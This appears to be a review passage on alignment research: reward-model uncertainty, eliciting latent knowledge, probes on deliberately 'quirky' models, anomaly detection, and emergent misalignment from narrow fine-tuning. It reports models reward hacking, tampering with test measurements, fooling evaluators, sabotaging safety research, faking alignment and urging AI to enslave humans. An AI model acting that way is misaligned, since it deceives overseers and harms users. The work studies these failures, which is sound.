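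Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Earlier work by Gleave and Irving (2022) also casts doubt on using the spread between members' scores as a warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that they found the spread only weakly related to the actual error, and that using it to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random. This may be partly because all their reward models came from the same pretrained language model.

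Using different models as judges may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models together evaluated a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The language model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

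### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining five separate models takes a lot of computing. *RewardUQ* (2026) reviews ensembles that need less because their members share one pretrained model and differ only in small parts, such as the output layer. These ensembles lose the variation in pretraining that helped most in the seed experiments. Ordinary ensembles also have no training penalty for related answers, unlike the diversity-trained heads that separated cows from grass.

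A Bayesian reward model replaces some or all of its fixed parameters with probability distributions, so one model can represent many possible reward functions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of factors that are zero or positive, and multiplies the list by a set of weights common to all answers. Both the factors and the weights have distributions, and training keeps most of them close to zero. This is meant to let a few meaningful factors determine the reward, with little influence from accidental cues such as length or phrasing.

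Duan and colleagues report that their method substantially reduces over-optimisation and is more robust on unfamiliar data. However, its preference for few factors is an inductive bias, and length could be one of the factors that remain if it predicts people's choices well in the comparisons. Its uncertainty estimate also covers only the reward functions that the method's design allows.

### When people want different things

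Reward multiplicity can arise because the data leave some questions open, as in the cases so far, or because the people giving feedback disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or what they took the question to be about.

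Suppose an assistant can give a short answer, a detailed one or a rambling one. Sixty percent of the labellers want brevity and rank the answers short, detailed, rambling, from best to worst. The other 40% want detail and rank them detailed, rambling, short. The developer pools all the comparisons without recording who made them.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
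| Short | 60% against detailed, 60% against rambling | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% against short, 100% against rambling | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% against short, 0% against detailed | 20% |

If labellers compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers by their average win rates. This matches the ranking from the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter places below it. Suppose labellers compare a short answer, a detailed one and a rambling one, and 60% prefer the short answer to the detailed one. The detailed answer can still rank first, but the short answer would win if the rambling one were not in the data. The reward model's ranking of two answers can thus depend on a third answer that almost nobody wants.

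Pooled votes can also hide how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer one answer, 40% strongly prefer another, and everyone reliably picks their favourite. The first answer wins 60% of the comparisons, just as it would if the minority's preference were slight.

Training more reward models on this data wouldn't reveal the problem. With enough comparisons, they would all learn the same compromise, and the small spread in their scores would show only that they agreed about the pooled votes.

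Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the example, the short answer beats both rivals 60% of the time. With one score per answer, this would imply that the rivals are equally good, yet the detailed answer beats the rambling one every time. A wide distribution for the short answer explains both results, because people tend to place it well above both rivals or well below them. If the model can predict scores in several categories, the distribution can have two peaks. A developer who saw two peaks would know to ask what a user wants, because the average score suits only some users.

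### What comparisons cannot say about disagreement

One common version of this approach predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer and treats the scores as normally distributed. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't identify both numbers. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%. So do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10, because multiplying everything by 10 leaves the fraction unchanged.

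The proof shows that comparisons leave a common scale and a common shift undetermined, which doesn't rule out learning from them that one answer divides people more than another. Ranking answers by, say, $r - s$ also gives the same order at any scale. But the scale matters once developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and an unknown scale makes the size of the predicted disagreement hard to interpret. The models that Fang and colleagues trained on comparisons alone also had trouble separating the mean from the standard deviation, and their predictions of the two were strongly correlated.

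Their solution is to add two *anchor* labels per answer, one recording whether it is above a low threshold of quality and the other whether it is above a high one. Suppose these thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If only 60% place it above 0 and 50% above 1, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is about 3.9. The two percentages determine the mean and standard deviation provided the scores are normally distributed, which may not be true of a population split into two camps.

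Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several labellers had judged each comparison. On one, adding anchors from an AI judge raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73.2% to 80.4%, but only from 57.7% to 58.2% on a second benchmark, where an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 59.3%. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the version without anchors soon began to produce worse answers, while those trained with anchored versions remained stable. These results are promising. But the anchors gave the reward models extra information from other AI systems, and another reward model judged the final answers, so the results don't show that the predicted disagreement matches disagreement among people.

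### Testing on requirements kept out of training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose holding back whole requirements from training, as well as individual examples. They divide the intended goal into many partial measures, called proxies, each with a way of measuring failure, a set of situations and a threshold for acceptable performance. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, another whether it stops fully at stop signs, and another how often it hits rare hazards. Developers train the system on some proxies and test it on others drawn at random from the same collection.

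This addresses a weakness of average test error. A car could improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more accurately while becoming worse at avoiding hazards. The proposal sets a separate requirement for hazards, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for failing it, however rare hazards are on real roads. Harmful answers in unusual styles could likewise have their own requirement.

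Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough. To detect a system that fails more than 5% of all requirements by a margin of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough to test 120 randomly drawn requirements with 35 fresh examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. Such a system has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the tolerated share of failures to 1% raises the number of requirements to 600. The calculation holds for any system, but only if the developer finalises the system before drawing the test. A developer who repairs the failures and tests again needs new requirements.

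The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements the developer samples from. If nobody thought to include "don't turn every answer into a list", the test can't detect that failure, and hundreds of near-duplicate requirements would add little. A system could also fail one crucial requirement and still be within the tolerated 1%.

Someone would have to show that the collection includes situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour before the proposal could detect a wrong goal. Developers would also need to know when a system that has learned some requirements will satisfy others it has never encountered. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that question open. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and search for missing ones, but that system might have the same blind spots as the one under test.

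## A code checker that reports the truth or the rater's opinion

A developer can test a requirement only if someone can tell whether the system has met it. Suppose a company trains a language model to say whether a piece of code works, using an engineer's verdicts as labels. The engineer labels only code that she fully understands, so every label is correct. Both "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit all the labels, but they lead to different answers when the code contains a bug that the engineer can't find.

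Friedl and colleagues use this example to show why correct feedback may not be enough. Code with a hidden bug is a distinguishing situation, but asking the engineer about it would make matters worse, because she would say that the code works. Her label would then rule out the company's intended goal, just as holding up the card did for the agent with the box and the camera. The company could wait for the program to crash, but a checker is meant to find the bug before then.

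### Eliciting latent knowledge

The checker may have worked out that the code is broken even if it reports that it works. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including about things that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce the problem with an automated vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

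To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after such a plan, the system has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the system's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

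Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out into terms that people use. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If the labels contain no mistakes, both get the same score, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. The human simulator fits better when people mislabel examples, because it reproduces their mistakes.

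One might try to get labels from people who know more than an observer does. Christiano and colleagues examine three ways of doing this and describe how each could fail:

- A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could think of exploiting. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred would get every label right, and would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.
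- AI assistants help people learn more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. Training a network to predict well may still be a cheaper way of acquiring some knowledge than any process that leads to human understanding. The system could then know things that people couldn't learn at a similar cost.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model might describe the vault without using anything like the concept of a diamond, so nobody would know how to get an answer about the diamond from it.

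The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the authors' organisation, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. They do this because they want methods that will still work when systems are far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore give little evidence about how often a reporter trained today would simulate its raters.

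### Mistakes that the agent can learn

Friedl and colleagues turn the informal argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they have no reliable access to what an agent considers probable. They can reward true answers when they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to rewarding honesty if the agent is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses will be correct. Problems arise when the developers don't know the answers.

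In the formal model, an *evaluator* rewards the agent for giving the answer that the evaluator thinks is most likely true. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct. The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who always misses the same kind of bug makes such mistakes, because the agent can learn to predict them. If the mistakes occur during training, every agent that performs optimally during training is an evaluation simulator.

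Suppose 3% of the code in training fails when a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it, and the engineer always misses this. Compare that with an engineer who has no blind spot but clicks the wrong button in a random 3% of cases.

| Engineer's labels | Honest checker agrees with | Evaluation simulator agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong about one kind of bug (3% of code) | 97% | 100% |
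| Wrong in a random 3% of cases | 97% | 97% |

Only the engineer's blind spot lets the simulator predict the labels better than a checker that reports the truth. Nobody can predict the engineer's random slips, so outside the blind spot the best guess about the label is still the truth.

The guarantee depends on the agent earning the highest possible reward. If the blind spot affected one program in 1,000, an honest checker would agree with 99.9% of the labels, and training that stopped at 99.5% agreement could produce such a checker. As with the mouse in the maze, revealing cases that are rare enough don't determine which goal an imperfectly trained system learns. Here, though, the revealing cases favour the wrong goal, so a developer would want them to be rare.

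### Perfect labels and indifferent training

When the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the conclusion is weaker. The training environment is then ambiguous between the two goals. By Friedl and colleagues' general result for such environments, training may return an agent that seeks the evaluator's approval everywhere. This agent does very badly by the intended goal once the evaluator starts to make mistakes.

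An optimal agent is certain to become an evaluation simulator if the training labels contain mistakes it can learn to predict. It may still become one if the labels are perfect, as long as the evaluator would make a mistake in at least one kind of situation outside training.

The result for perfect labels assumes that training is *indifferent* between the honest agent and the simulator. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, training could return either. The theorem follows quickly from this assumption. It wouldn't apply if a developer could show that training favours honest answers, perhaps because they take less computation. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that developers can't be certain of an honest agent when feedback depends only on behaviour, and it doesn't imply that an honest agent is unlikely.

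Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the trouble with the missing diamond can't arise. Every question is about the value of one variable, and both sides understand it the same way. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, which would be false for a checker whose verdict decides which code a company runs. This assumption helps to establish that an optimal agent has an accurate model of the world, so that its false answers count as dishonest rather than mistaken.

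Economists and statisticians have ways of rewarding people for honest forecasts, but these work on someone whose goals are fixed and who is rewarded for each forecast. A deployed code checker may receive no reward for its answers, so training has to give it a goal that leads it to answer honestly anyway.

### What past behaviour can predict

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent chooses whatever is best according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in training. They leave open what the model implies about other environments.

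In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It has learned exactly how well each one works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone a blood pressure that 40% of the training patients had naturally. Among that 40%, treatment B worked for everyone and treatment A for half. Two models of the world that fit all the training data make opposite predictions about the new patients:

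| Internal model | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The models can differ this much because nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure. The 40% give B a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. If A worked for everyone in the other 60% and B for no one, A would be 40 points ahead overall. If the reverse were true, B would be 80 points ahead, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

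Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can. If the agent knows nothing else about the patient, it will certainly not choose A when

$$P_B(\text{well}, z) - P_A(\text{well}, z) > 1 - P(z).$$

Here $P(z)$ is the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure $z$, and $P_B(\text{well}, z)$ is the share who had it and did well on B. In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 90% of training patients had that blood pressure and the treatments worked as well as before, the left side would be 0.45 and the right side 0.1, so the observer could rule out A. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training, and observing the agent in several environments also helps. If the observer knows that something has changed but has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

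These bounds assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the medical system has its own idea of health, and that it counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who pass the doctors' test, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. B's possible lead then ranges from −64 to 82 points, instead of −40 to 80. With no assumption about how the two ideas of health are related, it ranges from −100 to 100, and the observer can predict nothing from past behaviour. A code checker's developers are closer to this last case. They know that the engineer's opinion matches the truth on the labelled code, but not how often it does on code with bugs that she can't find.

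### Probes on models that answer falsely on cue

A developer can examine the checker's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from one layer's activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the checker represents the fact that the code is broken, a probe might detect this even when the checker says the code works.

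Testing this requires a model that gives false answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For addition, the mistake is to accept a result whose first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

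The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice. This training is itself ambiguous because the model's answer to those prompts always matches the truth, so a probe could learn to predict either. Prompts with Bob distinguish the two, because a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes.

Most probes on the middle layers tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob and following the truth.

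In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, because people can reliably label only easy cases. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for probes that followed Bob and 0.87 for probes trained with the correct answers to Alice's questions. Training on easy examples therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. The share was generally higher for more capable language models.

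Several conditions affected the results:

- Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer instead of the truth. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best one, judged only by familiar examples.
- On science questions, the best kind of probe recovered only 40% of the gap.
- Most of the models had been trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters, the best kind of probe recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76%.

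The results are encouraging for a simple method. The probes could have learned to predict the model's output, but in the middle layers they mostly didn't. This is evidence about inductive bias, which the theorem about indifferent training doesn't cover.

However, the experiment has no equivalent of the engineer's opinion, the alternative to the truth that matters most for the code checker. Bob is wrong about easy questions as well as hard ones, so the labels for Alice's easy questions already rule out "what Bob thinks". The engineer's opinion would agree with every label on easy code, so if the checker represents both her opinion and the truth, a probe trained on those labels could learn either. The quirky models also had to work out the truth to answer as Alice, whereas an evaluation simulator might not need to.

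### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can't separate the truth from a human opinion, perhaps a search that doesn't use them can. Collin Burns and others proposed such a method in 2022, called *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and looks for a probe whose two outputs behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Training minimises

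$$[\,p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\,]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain outputs. The loss is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.8.

Truth passes this test, but so do many other things. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe has the lowest possible loss. For example, you could toss a coin for each question and have the probe output 1 and 0 for heads, or 0 and 1 for tails. The engineer's opinion passes too, because an engineer who thinks the code works doesn't also think it fails.

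The test can't even separate truth from falsehood, because reversing a consistent probe's outputs gives another probe that is just as consistent, much as $-R$ fitted a person's choices as well as $R$ did. Researchers resolve this by checking the probe against some labelled examples.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones the search finds. They ran the search 50 times with different random seeds, using film reviews and a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the search usually found a probe that identified whether a review was positive. When the researchers added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of the runs, the probe instead identified the random word perfectly.

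Real data would rarely contain anything so odd. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review and described her as an expert whom everyone copied. The search found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompts described Alice's general views without giving her verdict on each example. In almost half of the runs, the search still found her opinion on the topic where it differed from the truth.

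The search seems to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. With ordinary prompts that may well be the truth, which would explain the method's early success. But a developer can't tell in advance what else is prominent, and a model trained on an engineer's verdicts is likely to represent her opinion prominently. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

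Results from the quirky models are somewhat more favourable to these searches, though not to their main claimed advantage. Mallen and colleagues found that unsupervised probes rarely predicted the model's output instead of the truth. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, as its inventors intended. It was also sensitive to the wording of prompts. On one language model, using ten or more styles of prompt instead of one reduced the share it recovered from 67% to slightly below zero, while the best probes trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

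### Flagging answers produced in an unusual way

A developer who can tell when a model's answer is untrustworthy may not need to extract the right one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for signs inside a network that it has produced an answer in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of the probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of outputs was from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and the method needed no examples of false answers.

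A score of 0.95 can still allow many false alarms. If the distances for both kinds of question followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of Bob's questions would also flag about 25% of Alice's. The developer would also have to choose the threshold without knowing what false answers look like.

A later study suggests that the method is less reliable than this average implies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports very high scores on arithmetic but mixed ones on other tasks. Detection was worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B, perhaps partly because many of the Llama models hadn't learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob, which left less to detect. But detection also did poorly on one task, judging the sentiment of reviews, where the behaviour differed a lot. Two models are too few to show whether detection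 gets harder as models improve.

Benchmarks for *measurement tampering* test a related ability. In these benchmarks, several measurements normally show whether an outcome has occurred, but something can change the measurements without producing the outcome. For a code checker, the outcome might be that a program works, and the measurements might be the results of several automatic tests. A program could pass all the tests by altering them.

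Fabien Roger and others built such benchmarks in 2023. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models to predict the measurements, then tested whether probes and further training could recover the real outcome using only examples with accurate measurements. This is close to the vault problem, since nobody labels cases of successful tampering. Unlike the quirky models, these models were not trained on the truth itself, so a probe might fail because the model never represented the outcome.

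### Models trained to explain activations

A probe can be used to answer only one fixed question, whereas a language model could in principle answer any question about another network's activations. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and others trained and evaluated language models to do this and called them *activation oracles*. Friedl and colleagues cite activation oracles as an interpretability method for predicting what a language model believes, and suggest using interpretability to provide feedback in training. Their theorem about perfect labels doesn't rule this out, because it covers only feedback on behaviour.

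Access to activations doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. The reporter in the vault example had full access to the system's internal computations, and the human simulator still fitted all its training data. Similarly, if people can check an activation oracle's explanations only when they already know what the activations represent, then "say what the activations represent" and "say what the developers would accept" could both fit its training data.

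Researchers need experiments to find out which of these an oracle learns. Friedl and colleagues call for models with hidden knowledge to test such methods on, an approach that also suits audits for hidden objectives. For the code checker, researchers could plant bugs in some programs that the engineer can't find, and keep those programs out of the oracle's training. They would also have to confirm that the checker had noticed the bugs, because an oracle can't report knowledge that the checker doesn't have.

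## Language models that learn a broader goal than they were taught

The game agents learned goals about as narrow as their tasks, such as reaching a corner or a yellow object. Developers train a language model on text about almost every kind of human conduct before they train it for a particular job, so it can fit a narrow set of examples by learning a very general tendency. In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

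### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The team *fine-tuned* two ordinary assistants, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which means they trained the finished models further on a small dataset. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the dataset had 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant never warned the user about.

According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* on the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave poor answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that artificial intelligence enslave humans. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also mentions praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

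The 20% comes from a small set of questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* points out that the training caused this failure, not a spontaneous change in the chatbots most people use.

At least three lessons fit the 6,000 examples:

- put security flaws in code;
- harm the user, whatever the request;
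- harm the user when the conversation resembles the training examples.

Every training example was a request for code, so the training data can't distinguish between these lessons. They lead to different answers to a question about making money, and a fifth of the model's answers fitted the second lesson. Most of its answers were still acceptable, so it hadn't learned that lesson consistently. "Goal" here means only a tendency in the model's behaviour, which is a looser sense than in the mazes.

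Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control led to broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is more informative because its answers were exactly the same as in the main experiment. The researchers suggested that the changed requests gave those answers an innocent explanation, so training no longer favoured a malicious one.

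Dubiński and colleagues tested this control again with GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, models trained on the classroom requests were misaligned close to 0% of the time. When they put the same questions inside a request for class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%, so an innocent explanation can work well in one model but leave misalignment that the standard questions miss in another.

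### Harmful answers that need a reminder

The third lesson is common. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models twice. The second test added a *system prompt* (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
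|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the helpful conversations had fixed the problem.

The reminder can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers went beyond poisoned food, so the model had learned a broad tendency to do harm, which it showed under the narrow condition that the prompt related to fish.

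Training on ordinary conversations after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python format. That was still about ten times the rate without the format.

These results make choice tests harder to rely on, because the tester would have to guess what the harmful training examples looked like, possibly without knowing there were any.

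### Why training finds the broad lesson

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others deliberately trained a model to behave badly in the area of its training data and normally elsewhere. They found that a model can learn this narrow lesson. If it could learn only the broad one, the earlier results would tell us little about which lesson training tends to produce. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability.

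A solution is efficient in this sense if a small change to the network's parameters fits the training data. It is stable if small disturbances to those parameters worsen the fit only slightly. Both measures compare solutions that fit the training data, so they describe the inductive bias that the earlier experiments revealed only through its effects.

A plausible reason is that the narrow behaviour requires an extra rule. To behave badly only when giving medical advice, a model needs both the harmful tendency and a rule about when to apply it. Training never rewards learning that rule, because the data contain no questions on other subjects. This resembles the argument that simple goals leave more of a network's parameters free. If so, adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects may help, though the mixed datasets show that the model may then learn a different condition from the intended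 one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each training step over time. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run behaved meaningfully better than another without fitting the training data less well. This is consistent with the idea that the broad solution is easy to find, but the experiment covered one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule may be too mild an intervention to lead training to a different solution.

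They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Popular chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach a model to be harmful, so some of the change may come from losing earlier safety training, which further training on almost anything can weaken.

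### How far the broad lesson reaches

"Harmful in general" also overstates how evenly the behaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, try to predict which questions will get harmful answers using only the model as it was *before* the harmful fine-tuning. They record the model's activations on the training prompts and take the average, $c$. For a new prompt with activations $a$, the distance is

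$$d = 1 - \cos(a, c),$$

which is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts from real users. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure uses the best-performing layer of each network and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt. Still, it shows that the extrapolation follows similarities the model had already learned.

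The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. Misalignment on the standard questions fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. The questions are conversational, which may explain why turning advice into code reduced the effect. But by that reasoning turning code into advice should have increased it, so the distance between the training data and the test questions is a useful predictor of misalignment but doesn't fully explain it.

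A developer could use it to choose what to test, starting with the prompts closest to the new training data. The developer would have to know which part of the training data was suspect but, unlike in the tests on maze agents, wouldn't need a list of features to vary.

### Cheating with and without permission

The harmful examples so far came from researchers, but a model can also produce them itself through *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that would fail its tests but exits before they run.

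In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported on language models that had learned to do this in coding tasks like those the company uses in its own training. The models went on to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims, although nobody had directly rewarded any of this.

The researchers then added a sentence to the training prompts to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still cheated in training, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, even in tests without that sentence.

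The reward was the same with and without permission to cheat, so the difference in results came from which lessons were consistent with it. A model that cheats without permission is doing something its developers would object to, and characters who do that in its training text tend to behave badly in other ways. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat and still be following instructions. MacDiarmid's team proposed that the prompt interrupts an association between cheating and misalignment that the model had learned from its training text.

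Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a publicly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints on how to cheat. They scored its misalignment on ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague for misconduct to expand its role. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with the permission sentence scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

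Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication with other models found no measurable benefit from the permission sentence. In some further experiments, models learned to cheat reliably but showed almost no wider misalignment, so how much cheating leads to wider misalignment must also depend on the model and the tasks.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as articles describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five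 runs without the documents.

A second set of documents did have the intended effect. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already make. After learning to cheat, the model gave that kind of moral reasoning more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They used one model and one set of tasks, and more documents might work better. With the first set, the model's answers changed as intended, but the effect of later training did not. Asking a model about its values may therefore not show how later training will affect them.

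### When permission becomes a trigger

Inoculation prompting can also leave a model with a tendency to give misaligned answers when the training prompt reappears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they included the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data was associated with a drop in misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

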